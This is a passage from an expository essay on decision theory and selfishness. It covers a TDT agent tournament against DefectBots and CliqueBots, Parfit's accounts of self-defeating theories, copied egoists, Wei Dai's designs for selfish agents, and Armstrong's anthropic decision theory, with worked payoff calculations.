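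The strict policy also improves TDT agents' chances against CliqueBots. If TDT agents have a share *y* and CliqueBots a share *z*, their fertilities are 2 + 4*y*² and 2 + 4*z*², so whichever program is more common at the start tends to win. Orthonormal describes this as at least a fair fight. Selfish agents do worse, since CliqueBots eventually displace them even after starting out rare.

But the strict policy works very slowly when TDT agents are rare, because they benefit from it only when Omega picks three of them together. If they start at 10% of a population and the rest are DefectBots, the population has to grow about 260,000-fold before they reach 25% under the strict policy, but only about 530-fold under the open policy. Above 25%, the strict policy becomes much better, and the TDT agents go from 50% to 90% while the population grows about 15-fold.

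So a far-sighted TDT agent should cooperate in mixed trios while its program is rare and stop when the program becomes common. This combined policy can also beat CliqueBots. In a population of 70% DefectBots, 20% TDT agents and 10% CliqueBots, the TDT agents at first cooperate in mixed trios and gain on both other programs. After they pass 25% of the population, they switch to the strict policy. They now outnumber the CliqueBots, so they take over, whereas selfish TDT agents would eventually lose from the same starting point.

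The best moment to switch depends slightly on how the tournament ends. If Omega stops it when the population reaches a set size, maximizing the number of TDT agents also maximizes their share, so the two goals are equivalent. The best point to switch is then about 22%, where 4*y* + 12*y*³ = 1. This is slightly below 25% because cooperating makes the population grow faster, which uses up some of the growth left before the end.

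### One's own descendants or everyone's

"Distant descendants" could mean the agent's own descendants or those of all TDT agents, and the difference matters. Suppose a mixed trio meets in a population of a million that consists almost entirely of TDT agents. If the two TDT agents in the trio cooperate, each has three children instead of two. With the rest of the tournament held fixed, each can then expect 50% more descendants.

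The harm falls on other agents. When a DefectBot joins two TDT agents that follow the strict policy, the trio adds a net two TDT agents, whereas a trio of three TDT agents adds 15, so each such meeting results in 13 fewer TDT agents. If the population then grows 32-fold, the six extra DefectBots and their descendants reduce the number of TDT agents by about 78 in total. Spread over a million family lines, that loss is far too small to outweigh one extra child.

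An agent that counts only its own descendants would therefore still cooperate if it considered only this trio. It would defect if it counted the descendants of all TDT agents, because it would then compare a gain of two with a loss of 78. Alternatively, it could keep counting only its own descendants but recognise that every TDT agent in a similar trio will make the same choice. If they all cooperated, its descendants would face the DefectBots that the other trios produced, so they would do better under the strict policy.

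Whose children the agent cares about does matter once it looks beyond the next generation. Orthonormal compares the logic to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by overusing a shared resource. TDT agents can avoid such tragedies if enough agents' choices are correlated. A CDT agent that cared only about its own distant descendants could not, because it would treat the choices in other trios as fixed.

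This also partly resolves the doubt about whether a TDT agent would treat its own trio as settled. A far-sighted agent can accept that its trio is settled and still want TDT agents to defect in mixed trios, because its descendants have not yet met their partners.

### How policy affects an agent's partners

Douglas Knight, a reader, objected that even a maximally selfish agent can't consider its trio in isolation. His objection depends on Omega picking one trio at a time. If Omega sorted a whole generation into trios at once, an agent would play before any of that round's children could affect it, and the simple comparison of three children with two would be correct.

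Knight gave a rough calculation for a population that starts with one DefectBot. If the TDT agents defect against it, it has two children, and the DefectBot and its children have three meetings with pairs of TDT agents. If they cooperate, it has eight children, and there are nine such meetings. He admitted that the calculation relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as that the DefectBot's children meet only original TDT agents. He guessed that an agent that valued every child equally would probably still cooperate, though a proper answer would depend on its exact goal and perhaps on the starting population.

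The objection therefore weakens the case for changing the agents' goal, but the case remains because the effect on a selfish agent's own partners may be too small to justify the strict policy.

Knight also pointed out that "maximise your number of children" doesn't fully specify a goal when the number is uncertain. He imagined a game in which defecting always yields one child and cooperating in the *N*th trio yields *N*. If everyone cooperates, the population grows so quickly that Omega may never pick a particular agent. If everyone defects, the population stays the same size and Omega eventually picks everybody. A sufficiently risk-averse agent would choose to have one child for certain rather than risk having none for the chance of many.

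### Discounting and the last round

In a tournament that never ends, an agent's descendants can increase without limit under either policy, so the agent can't choose between the policies by comparing final numbers. It needs another standard, such as its program's eventual share, or it can give later descendants less weight. Orthonormal says in a footnote that the solution may fail if agents discount the future too heavily or expect the game to end soon.

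The discount rate would have to be very high. Suppose the population is almost all TDT agents, and an agent cares about the net number of TDT agents each round adds but gives later additions less weight. It prefers to cooperate in the mixed trio only if this weight falls more than 256-fold each time the population doubles. At a lower rate, the later losses to DefectBots outweigh the two extra TDT agents now.

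A known last round has a more definite effect, because the children from that round never play and the extra DefectBots can do no further harm. An agent that wants as many TDT agents as possible at the end should cooperate in the mixed trio, because that adds two. An agent that wants the largest share should still defect if TDT agents make up more than a quarter of the population. So the two goals require different moves in the last round, though they require the same moves for most of the game.

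An agent that counts numbers should start cooperating in mixed trios shortly before the end. If TDT agents make up nearly the whole population, it should start when the population has less than about 15% left to grow. This late change doesn't undo the earlier policy. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last round can destroy cooperation from the end backwards, because players cooperate early to encourage cooperation later. Here each agent plays once, and TDT agents cooperate with two copies in the last round for the same reason as in the first.

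### Orthonormal's defence of consequentialism

Orthonormal used the puzzle to defend consequentialism, the view that we should choose acts by their consequences. Critics often argue that a consequentialist would have to choose some acts that would be disastrous as a general practice. Orthonormal replies that such arguments assume either short-sighted goals or causal decision theory. The post applies this to Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of a surgeon who could secretly kill one healthy traveller and use his organs to save five patients. Under CDT, a surgeon who was sure of keeping the secret would go ahead. Under TDT, she would not, because other people could work out what a TDT surgeon would do and would stay away from hospitals. Orthonormal also proposes, without proof, that valuing all consequences correctly and using a good decision theory is at least as good as following any set of moral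 rules. The tournament supports the narrower point that a policy can look good in each case and still turn out badly over time. It gives less support to the argument about the surgeon. As one reader objected, if she is certain that nobody will ever work out what she has done, people have no reason to avoid hospitals, and the argument against killing the traveller no longer holds.

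## In what sense selfishness defeats itself

One could answer that the TDT agents never lost the tournament. They wanted as many immediate children as possible, and in each trio they made the choice that brought them the most. DefectBots and CliqueBots took population share from them, but no TDT agent cared about that share.

Several readers of the puzzle took this line. One argued that nobody can fairly criticise the agents for failing at something they weren't trying to do. Counting TDT agents against DefectBots wrongly treats the prisoner's dilemma as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. Another reader objected that if the TDT agents all became CliqueBots, they would drive out the DefectBots and have far more children in the long run. But those extra children would be born to their descendants, not to them, and the agents don't care about that. As someone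 else pointed out, the agents could also make more paperclips by becoming paperclip maximisers, and that would do just as little for their actual goal.

This is a good answer to any complaint about population shares. However, the TDT agents in the tournament belong to many generations. Those that play late have fewer children because earlier ones cooperated with DefectBots, and the late players do care about their own children. So maximal selfishness may still fail by its own standard.

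### Parfit's kinds of self-defeat

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, examines the objection that a theory fails in its own terms. He says this is the only objection that needs no assumptions from outside the theory. His main example is the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. Maximal selfishness has the same form, except that the aim concerns how many children the agent has instead of how well his life goes.

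A theory is *indirectly individually self-defeating* for someone if trying to achieve its aims makes him achieve them less well on the whole. Parfit is interested in people who never do what is worse for them but would still be better off with a different disposition. He sets aside people who are bad at pursuing their aims, such as a thief who keeps getting caught.

One example is Kate, a writer who wants above all to write good books. She works until she collapses and would be happier if she worked less. But she would work less only if she cared less about her books, and then her work would bore her. Another example is the stranded hitchhiker described earlier, who in Parfit's version is a driver whose car has broken down in a desert. He can't escape by deciding to keep his promise of a reward, because he knows that he never does what is worse for him and that paying will be worse for him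 once he is home.

Parfit doesn't think such cases refute the Self-interest Theory. If a selfish disposition is bad for someone, the theory implies that he should get rid of it if he can. Similarly, if a patient ignores his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate and dies, we have no reason to criticise the doctor.

A theory is *directly individually self-defeating* if someone who successfully follows it is certain to achieve his own aims less well than if he hadn't followed it successfully. Parfit argues that this can't happen to the Self-interest Theory. Following it successfully means doing whatever is best for oneself, and a person has the same aim throughout his life, so his successful acts at different times can't together make his life worse.

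A theory is *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone in a group successfully follows it, each of them is certain to achieve his own aims less well than if nobody had. Selfish CDT fits this definition when the agents who follow it play a prisoner's dilemma with each other.

Selfish TDT agents avoid this within a single trio. Parfit assumes in his dilemmas that no one's choice affects anyone else's, and he judges each act with the others held fixed, as a CDT agent would. TDT agents treat their choices as correlated, so they cooperate, and each has more children than if all had defected. Their selfishness can therefore defeat itself only through its effects on later trios.

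### Early and late generations

Under the open policy, each TDT agent in a mixed trio gains a child. But the policy also leads to extra DefectBots, and because of them later TDT agents average 3.5 children at the even split, instead of the almost six they could have had under the strict policy.

This doesn't quite meet Parfit's definition, because some TDT agents do better under the open policy. Those in the first mixed trio keep the extra child whatever happens later.

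Suppose a large population starts at the even split. Under the open policy, a TDT agent averages 3.5 children each time Omega picks it. Under the strict policy, it averages only 3 at first, because it gives up the extra child in mixed trios, but this average rises as DefectBots become rarer.

| TDT agents' share under the strict policy | Original TDT agents that have already played | Average children of a TDT agent picked at that point |
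|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 3.0 |
| 61% | 31% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 57% | 4.6 |
| 95% | 74% | 5.6 |

The strict policy overtakes the open one when TDT agents make up about 61% of the population, which has by then grown by 87%. About three in ten of the original TDT agents play before that point and would do better under the open policy, while the rest do better under the strict one.

An agent doesn't know in advance when Omega will pick it. Averaged over all the possible times, an original TDT agent can expect about 4.4 children if every TDT agent follows the strict policy, and 3.5 if every one follows the open policy. In Parfit's version of his dilemma for uncertain outcomes, everyone's expected benefit falls if each person takes an expected benefit for himself. Maximal selfishness is collectively self-defeating in this sense when judged before anyone has played, but when judged at each agent's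 turn, it benefits the early players and harms the later ones.

One of Parfit's examples also concerns offspring. When land is overcrowded, each peasant may do better by having more children, but if they all have more, they all do worse. The peasants suffer from one another's choices, but the first players in the tournament have already left by the time the extra DefectBots start to do harm.

A closer parallel is what Parfit calls an intertemporal dilemma. The Present-aim Theory, which he describes as a rival to the Self-interest Theory, holds that a person should do whatever best achieves the aims he has at the time. Parfit writes that at any given moment he best achieves his own aims by not wasting energy on being tidy, but his untidiness makes him achieve less at every later moment. The tournament has the same structure, with generations in place of moments.

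Parfit uses these dilemmas to challenge defenders of self-interest. If they reject the Present-aim Theory because it works out badly over a whole life, they have to explain why it doesn't matter that self-interest works out badly over a whole group. Anyone who thinks the TDT agents should care about their own later descendants but not about their copies' descendants faces the same difficulty. If the losses of later generations are a reason to look beyond one's immediate children, the losses of other TDT agents may be a reason to look beyond one's own family.

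### Whether collective self-defeat refutes selfishness

Parfit says that selfishness doesn't defeat itself. He imagines an argument between a group of self-interested people and a group of altruists. The altruists point out that they are better off, even in self-interested terms. The others reply that each altruist is still doing what he knows will be worse for himself, and is better off only because he is lucky to live among other altruists. The altruists answer that although each of them does worse for himself, together they do better.

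Parfit accepts this last point, but he doesn't think it refutes the Self-interest Theory. The theory applies to everyone, but it is about what each individual should do, and it succeeds for each individual. If people were instead choosing a code of conduct to teach in schools, self-interest would lead them to choose some version of morality.

He is more critical of ordinary morality, because he thinks a moral theory should work as a collective code. Many of his examples are about parents who feel bound to put their own children first. In the most extreme one, two strangers each have four children, all in mortal danger. The parents cannot communicate, and each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both put their own children first, they save two children when they could have saved six.

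Parfit proposes that in such cases everyone should ideally do what is better for everybody's children. If some people won't join in, a parent should still contribute as long as enough others do to leave the contributors' own children better off than if nobody had contributed. He allows an exception for cases like that of the eight children, since parents who love their children may be unable to let one of them die.

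This rule recommends cooperating in the mixed trio, because both cooperators have more children than if neither had cooperated. The DefectBot's free riding doesn't change this. So Parfit's repair for a single group recommends what selfish TDT agents already do. His rule would yield the strict policy only if we applied it to all the TDT agents that ever play.

Decision theorists have a similar dispute about whether faring badly counts against a way of choosing. Suppose a predictor offers someone two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million only if the predictor expects her to leave the $1,000 behind. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that it is rational to take both boxes, which gets her $1,000 more whatever the other box holds, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and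 Soares instead judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. By that measure, something is wrong with an agent that expects 3.5 children at the even split when it could have expected 4.4, though on Schwarz's view it may just be in a situation that penalises rational choices.

Parfit's defence of self-interest seems weaker for copies than for people. A person decides only how she will act, and can say that other people's choices are up to them. Whoever writes a program that thousands of copies will run is choosing for all of them, which is much more like choosing a code to teach in schools. At the even split, a programmer who wanted each of the original agents to have as many children as possible would not make them maximally selfish. The agents in the tournament can blame their selfishness on whoever wrote their program, but an agent that can change itself before it is copied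 can't.

### An agent about to be copied

The discussion under Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* includes a simple case of this kind. An egoist learns that someone will copy it and then let one of the two copies choose between having 1 unit of pleasure itself and giving 2 units to the other copy.

Suppose that before the copying, the egoist thinks it is equally likely to end up as either copy. If the chooser keeps the 1 unit, the egoist has a 50% chance of enjoying it, for an expected value of 0.5. If the chooser gives, the egoist has a 50% chance of receiving 2 units, for an expected value of 1. So the egoist wants the chooser to give. After the copying, the chooser knows which copy it is. It gets 1 unit by keeping and nothing by giving, so it keeps.

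The egoist doesn't need to think the chances are exactly equal. If it assigns probability *q* to being the chooser, keeping is worth *q* and giving is worth 2(1 − *q*), so it prefers giving whenever *q* is below two thirds.

TDT doesn't remove the conflict here, because only one copy has a choice. Its gift isn't correlated with any gift from the other copy, so a selfish TDT agent that knows it is the chooser gains nothing by giving. If both copies had the same choice, this would be the twin prisoner's dilemma with *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, and selfish TDT agents would both give, so each would receive 2.

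In Parfit's terms, the egoist's selfish disposition is bad for it before the copying, and it should replace that disposition if it can, much like the driver stranded in the desert. But when Parfit argues that self-interest can't be directly self-defeating for an individual, he relies on a person having the same aim at all times. The egoist begins as one agent with one aim and becomes two agents whose aims conflict. If we count both copies as the egoist, its later acts can make things worse for it even though each copy successfully does what is best for itself.

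### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Wei Dai asks how one could build selfishness into an agent and describes three designs. He then checks whether each is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with that design would not want to change it after examining it. His test is the coin toss described earlier, where a UDT agent pays $100 even after losing. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so at that point an agent that would refuse to pay after losing would want to change its design.

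In one design, the agent's utility depends on what it perceives. The usual example is AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about what it will observe next. Such an agent is selfish because it never perceives anyone else's pleasure. According to Wei Dai, it refuses to pay in the coin toss and so is not stable.

A participant in the discussion illustrated this with a simplified AIXI that considers only two possible worlds, one for each result of the toss, and gives each a probability of one half. When it sees the losing result, it gives the other world a probability of zero, so paying looks like a pure loss. It is less clear what the full AIXI would do. No computer could run it, but it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, so none of them can contain it.

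A second design gives the agent a fixed utility function over states of the world, as in UDT, and a detailed description of the individual it should care about. This design is stable because nothing the agent observes changes what it values. Wei Dai doubts that it fits humans, since nobody is born with a detailed self-description in their brain.

In the remaining design, the agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, so over time it comes to care only about itself. This design is not stable either, because at each stage the agent can foresee that it will stop caring about someone it cares about now.

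In the case of the copied egoist, an agent that values its own perceptions keeps the 1 unit once it is the chooser, and so does an agent whose concern narrows with each observation. Before the copying, the second agent cares about both future copies, since both will share everything it has observed so far. When one copy sees that it is the chooser and the other sees that it isn't, each stops caring about the other.

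With a fixed description, the result depends on whom the description fits. If it fits both copies, they share one goal and the chooser gives up its unit. If it fits only "the copy in the left-hand room", both copies want that copy to do well, so a chooser in the right-hand room gives up its unit and a chooser in the left-hand room keeps it. The design is stable because the copies never disagree, but it lets a copy care more about the other copy than about itself, which few people would call selfish.

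Wei Dai also asks what an agent should do if it finds that its values have been narrowing. Judged by its current values, an AI of this kind should freeze them. A human might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and go back to the values he had before it began. If he went back to before his first observation, he would no longer be selfish. Wei Dai doesn't say which is right, and concludes that selfishness may raise as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism.

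### Goals that contain the word "me"

One participant in the same discussion thought that an agent could use a pointer instead of a detailed description of itself. For example, a number in a computer's memory may mark a position in a file on that computer. The number still works if someone moves the computer to another room, but if someone copies the number to a different computer, it marks a position in a different file.

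A goal such as "gain resources for me" works in the same way. Two copies can run the same code and still pursue different outcomes, because "me" refers to a different agent in each. A utility function assigns a number to every state of the world, so this goal isn't strictly a utility function until we know which agent "me" refers to. Agents that learn from rewards are an even simpler example, because each one pursues its own reward signal.

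This is why the TDT agents in the tournament can share a decision procedure without sharing a goal.

A sufficiently intelligent agent might prevent this divergence before it starts. When the program starts up and has not yet observed anything, it doesn't know which copy it is. It could then adopt a utility function that adds up the selfish utilities of all the copies, each weighted by the probability of being that copy. With two copies, this is

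*U* = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂.

When both weights are one half, keeping scores 0.5 and giving scores 1, the same scores the egoist calculated before the copying. But now the chooser gives, because it still has this utility function when it learns which copy it is. The copies don't need to bargain, since they reason identically until they observe something different.

This differs from caring equally about every copy because the weights aren't always equal. If the agent began with a 90% probability of being the chooser, keeping would score 0.9 and giving 0.2, so the chooser would keep.

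In the tournament, such a change would make the agents care about players outside their own trio as well as those in it. An agent that weights all the original TDT agents equally counts the children that others lose when they later meet the extra DefectBots. At the even split it would prefer the strict policy, because each original agent could then expect 4.4 children.

The argument applies best to idealised agents. A real agent may not know that it has copies, it may be unable to change its own code before observing something, or its design may not allow the change. For example, two human sociopaths could hardly adopt a weighted average of their interests without major changes to their brains.

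### What the chooser has reason to do

If the egoist doesn't change itself in time, the chooser will remember having wanted the chooser to give. But it can reply that this was the wish of an agent that might have become either copy, and that it now knows which one it is. It still wants what is best for itself, and giving is worse for it.

Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that someone who can bind herself to a profitable plan beforehand should do so. Such binding turns the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan instead of deciding based on its own information and goals. If the egoist bound its copies in this way, the chooser would give, but that wouldn't show that giving was a rational choice for a selfish chooser. If the egoist's goals were instead replaced before the copying, the chooser would decide for itself and give because it wanted to.

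The egoist can depart from its earlier plan without being inconsistent. By the time it chooses, it has learned which copy it is, and its desire for its own pleasure no longer covers the other copy's pleasure. Schwarz discusses the principle that an agent should be able to rationally carry out any plan it could rationally choose, and he shows that some forms of CDT violate it. But he assumes that the agent's basic desires stay the same and that it learns nothing relevant, and neither holds here. The earlier egoist has a good reason to change itself while it can, but if it fails to, that reason gives the later chooser no selfish motive for giving.

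### Which copy counts as oneself

The egoist's preference before the copying also depends on which copies it regards as its future self. The table gives the value of each policy from the egoist's point of view.

| Whom the egoist counts as its future self | The chooser keeps | The chooser gives |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two copies, with equal chances | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both copies together | 1 | 2 |
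| Only the copy that will choose | 1 | 0 |
| Only the other copy | 0 | 2 |
| Neither copy | 0 | 0 |

The charge that selfishness defeats itself applies only if the egoist counts both copies as itself, or thinks it could become either. An egoist that expects to survive only as the chooser wants the chooser to keep, and has no reason to change itself. One that expects to survive only as the other copy wants the chooser to give, but only in the way that any selfish person would like strangers to be generous. One that expects to survive as neither has no selfish interest in the choice.

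Some people do think about copies in this way. They hold that a person is a pattern rather than a particular body, so two identical copies in identical rooms are the same person. *notes on can you control the past* accepts this, but adds that the two are true copies only as long as their observations match. On that view, the egoist is right to count both copies beforehand, and the chooser is right to count only itself once it has received an offer that the other copy hasn't. Others expect that they would see a copy as a separate person who shared their memories.

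In the chapter "Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters", Parfit discusses a person who divides in two. He believes that most of us are wrong about what makes someone the same person over time, and that correcting this mistake should change what we think we have reason to do. If he is right, the egoist has to decide whether to care about its copies by asking which of its relations to them gives it a reason to, not by finding out which copy will really be itself. It may find that it has the same relation to both.

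One reader of the tournament puzzle remarked that maximal selfishness is "precisely the behaviour you don't want" in one's copies or descendants. The case of the copied egoist supports this for an agent that expects to live on as its copies. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* argues that evolutionary pressures on software emulations of human brains would favour the opposite extreme, groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

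But the remark doesn't fit the agents in the tournament as orthonormal describes them. A maximally selfish agent wants to have children and doesn't care what they do afterwards, so it has no reason to want them to be less selfish than it is. However, a player that regarded its children, which are near-copies of it, as its future selves would have a selfish reason to care how many children they had. TDT would then lead it to stop cooperating in mixed trios once its program was common.

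## Caring about copies or choosing as one with them

An agent may help its copy because it values the copy's payoff, or because it expects the copy to choose as it does. In the donation game, where a cooperator gives up *c* so that the other player gains *b*, we can measure each reason's strength with a single number.

Let *w* again be the value an agent puts on one unit of the other player's payoff, in units of its own. A causal reasoner cooperates when

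*wb* > *c*.

Let *r* be the amount by which the agent's own cooperation raises the probability that the other player cooperates. It is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for a player whose choice has no connection with the agent's. A selfish agent that makes a correlated choice cooperates when

*rb* > *c*,

which is the condition given earlier for EDT.

*r* can be between 0 and 1 when an agent is unsure how the other player decides. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* describes Aomame, an FDT agent who faces Randolf, who picks at random between CDT and FDT. If Randolf chooses as she does whenever he uses FDT, and defects otherwise, *r* is the probability that he uses FDT.

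### An agent that does both

Now suppose an agent cares about the other player and also makes a correlated choice. If it cooperates, its own expected payoff changes by *rb* − *c*. The other player receives *b* but is also likelier, by *r*, to cooperate and pay the cost, so the other player's expected payoff changes by *b* − *rc*. The agent values the two changes together at

*rb* − *c* + *w*(*b* − *rc*),

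which is positive when

*b*/*c* > (1 + *wr*)/(*r* + *w*).

The table shows how large the ratio of benefit to cost must be before the agent cooperates.

| | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1/4 | *w* = 1/2 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | Never cooperates | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| *r* = 1/4 | 4 | 2.125 | 1.5 | 1 |
| *r* = 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| *r* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If one of the numbers is one half and the other is zero, the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. If both are one half, it has to be more than 1.25 times the cost. In the button game the benefit is 1.5 times the cost, so an agent for which both are one half presses the second button, though it would not if either number were zero. It expects pressing to leave it with half a child fewer and its partner with two more, and it values those two as much as one of its own.

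This is not a mistake if the agent really cares that much about its partner. But suppose a designer set *w* at one half because the partner has an even chance of being a copy, hoping that concern for the partner would stand in for correlated choice. If the agent makes correlated choices anyway, it counts its connection to the partner twice and gives more than the designer intended.

The same error would matter in evolution. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) examines what goal natural selection would make animals appear to have. In its model, *r* is an altruist's chance of having an altruistic partner minus a non-altruist's chance of having one. Altruists become more common when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the partner and *c* is the cost to the altruist. If *r* is one half, an animal that counted *r*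 twice would also help when *b*/*c* was between 1.25 and 2, even though helping in that range makes its type rarer.

Okasha and Martens compare two goals that give the right answer in the donation game. One is the animal's own payoff plus *r* times its partner's. The other, which the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979, is selfish but partly hypothetical. It gives weight *r* to what the animal would get if its partner made the same choice, and weight 1 − *r* to what it gets given its partner's actual choice. With either goal, cooperating is better by *rb* − *c*. In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens similarly compares CDT with the biological practice of crediting animals with the effects they have on relatives.

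The goal that includes the partner's payoff already involves what Okasha and Martens call harmless double counting. It adds the help the animal receives and subtracts part of what the partner loses by helping. Neither amount depends on what the animal does, so neither affects its choice. For an agent whose choices are correlated with its partner's, both amounts do depend on its choice. Together they add *r*(*b* − *rc*) to the value of cooperating, which is the excess in the combined formula when *w* equals *r*.

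### When caring is not enough

In the donation game, a gift is worth the same whether or not the other player also gives. Okasha and Martens also consider games in which mutual cooperation brings each player an extra gain or loss. In these games, caring about the partner and choosing as one with it lead to different behaviour, and natural selection favours the behaviour that fits Grafen's partly hypothetical goal.

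Suppose an agent that cooperates loses 2 and gives its partner 1, and if both cooperate, each gets an extra 3 and ends up with 2. A causal reasoner that values its copy's payoff as much as its own may still defect. If it expects its copy to defect, it would lose 2 by cooperating and the copy would gain only 1. Two such agents can therefore both defect and get nothing. A selfish agent that treats its choice as also settling its copy's compares 2 each from cooperating with 0 from defecting, and cooperates.

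*Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (2017) reaches a general result about coordination games, where players do best by matching each other's choices. These games can have bad equilibria, which are poor outcomes that no player can improve by changing only its own choice. Altruism can't remove these equilibria, but morality sometimes can, if players give some weight to what would happen to them if everyone acted as they do.

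Large groups have a similar problem. In *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, a voter called Molly prefers one candidate because she thinks he will do more for everybody's welfare. Her vote is very unlikely to decide the election, and getting to the polls is inconvenient. Under CDT she may do best to stay at home, and if enough of his supporters reason the same way, he loses. Molly cares about everyone, so she wouldn't be staying at home out of selfishness. Under FDT she votes if she thinks enough other people decide similarly enough to her, and she would do so even if she wanted him to win for purely selfish reasons.

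### Equal and unequal roles

When *r* is 1, cooperating changes each player's payoff by *b* − *c*, and the agent values the two changes together at

(1 + *w*)(*b* − *c*).

This is positive whenever *b* is greater than *c* and *w* is above −1, so even an agent that mildly disliked its copy would cooperate. For the same reason, a TDT agent in the mixed trio makes the same move whether or not it values its copy's children.

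Concern for copies does matter when only one copy can help. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of a woman who will lose her memory overnight. On Monday she can give up one chocolate so that her Tuesday self gets three. Her Tuesday self can give nothing back, so the Monday self would gain nothing from a correlation between their choices. Under both CDT and FDT, she gives up the chocolate if she values each later chocolate at more than a third of one eaten now. The copied egoist was in the same position, because the other copy had no choice to make.

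Roles can also be unequal when both copies can help, and the choice can then depend on both concern and correlation. Suppose the left-hand copy can give the other 3 by giving up 2, while the right-hand copy can give only 1 by giving up one half. If both give, the left-hand copy is worse off by 1 and the right-hand copy is better off by 2.5. A selfish left-hand copy would refuse even if certain that the other would make the same choice. If it values the other's payoff at *w* times its own, joint giving is worth 2.5*w* − 1, so it gives when *w* is above 0.4. Without the correlation, *w* would have to be above two thirds.

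It is also less clear that the copies would choose alike, because they no longer face the same problem. Armstrong points out that agents in different positions can disagree about who should get most of the gains from cooperating, which turns the decision into a negotiation. He doesn't propose a method for dividing the gains. Two copies in identical positions have nothing to negotiate, because neither can gain at the other's expense when both follow the same strategy. The same would be true of copies in different positions if they valued each other's payoffs as much as their own, because they would both want the largest total.

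### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong's main examples concern agents that don't know how many copies of them exist. He calls his approach anthropic decision theory. Anthropic reasoning is reasoning from the fact that one exists. He regards his theory as a version of UDT and FDT for such cases.

His central case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell which day it is. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

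Philosophers disagree about whether Beauty should think the probability of heads is a half or a third when she wakes. Armstrong avoids the dispute by asking which policy is best given the coin's ordinary 50% chance of landing heads. If the coin lands tails, Beauty buys the coupon on both days or on neither, because she is in the same situation each time.

Let the price be *x* pounds. If Beauty cares about the total her waking selves gain, buying loses her *x* on heads and gains her 2(1 − *x*) on tails. Her expected gain is 1 − 3*x*/2, so she buys at any price below two thirds of a pound. If she cares about the average gain per waking self, she gains only 1 − *x* on tails. Her expected gain is then 1/2 − *x*, so she buys at any price below 50p.

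Armstrong finds two possible answers for a selfish Beauty, who cares about only one of her waking selves. In his version, the experimenters create two copies on tails and just one of them on heads. If she counts whichever copy exists on heads as herself, because it would have the same mind, she buys below 50p. If she identifies with one physical copy, she doesn't care what happens when the coin lands heads and only the other copy exists, which has a 25% chance. At a price of *x*, she then loses *x* with probability 1/4 and gains 1 − *x* with probability 1/2, so she buys below two thirds of a pound.

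| What Beauty cares about | Average value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| The total gain of all copies | 1 − 3*x*/2 | £2/3 |
| The average gain of the copies | 1/2 − *x* | £1/2 |
| Herself, as a mind | 1/2 − *x* | £1/2 |
| Herself, as a physical copy | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | £2/3 |

At a price of 60p, then, Beauty's choice depends on what she cares about, even though her copies always choose alike. In the donation game, concern for an exact copy made no difference. The difference is that concern for a copy there multiplies the value of cooperating by 1 + *w*, which can't turn a gain into a loss. Beauty has a second copy only on tails, so concern increases the value of winning the bet but not the cost of losing it. If she identifies with her mind and gives the other copy weight *w*, her highest price is

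(1 + *w*)/(2 + *w*),

which rises from 50p when *w* is 0 to 60p when *w* is one half and about 67p when *w* is 1.

Armstrong extends this approach to agents that aren't identical by defining a "linking" as a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. If two copies in a prisoner's dilemma both believe that they will choose alike, they both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they both believe that they will choose differently, they both defect, which makes the belief false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then chooses the act with the best expected outcome given that linking.

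A causal theorist could object that treating the choices as linked already assumes that CDT is wrong. Armstrong replies that causal reasoners would also want other agents, including their own future copies, to follow his principle. As with the copied egoist, this is a reason to make copies that follow the principle, but it gives a selfish copy that already exists no reason to follow it.

### Do parents value their children?

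Beauty might pay 65p for the coupon because she thinks tails has a probability of two thirds, or because she gives it one half and cares about all her copies. Someone who saw her buy it could not tell which. A LessWrong discussion about parents raised a similar problem.

In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, SilasBarta starts from a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which the rescuer saves only those who will later pay one cent. A survivor might pay because they value the rescuer's having the money. Or they might be entirely selfish but use a decision theory that leads them to pay, since nobody who decides otherwise gets rescued. SilasBarta prefers the second explanation because it doesn't require an extra value.

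The post then applies the same two explanations to parents. We could say that they value their children's welfare as well as their own, or that they value only their own but have a decision theory that could survive natural selection. In the second explanation, selection corresponds to the rescuer, because people can decide whether to look after a child only if their ancestors looked after theirs. SilasBarta doesn't think that parents consciously reason like this, and suggests that love may be how the right decision feels from the inside. The post applies the same analysis to prisoners who refuse to betray each other.

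A commenter called Perplexed thought that all of this belonged in the utility function. In this view, natural selection gave people an ordinary decision theory and then adjusted what they value. The hitchhiker pays because breaking a promise would feel worse than losing the money, and the driver can judge from body language whether a promise is sincere. Parents include their children's welfare in their goals. Prisoners who won't betray a friend aren't in a real prisoner's dilemma, because the usual payoffs leave out how much they would hate being informers.

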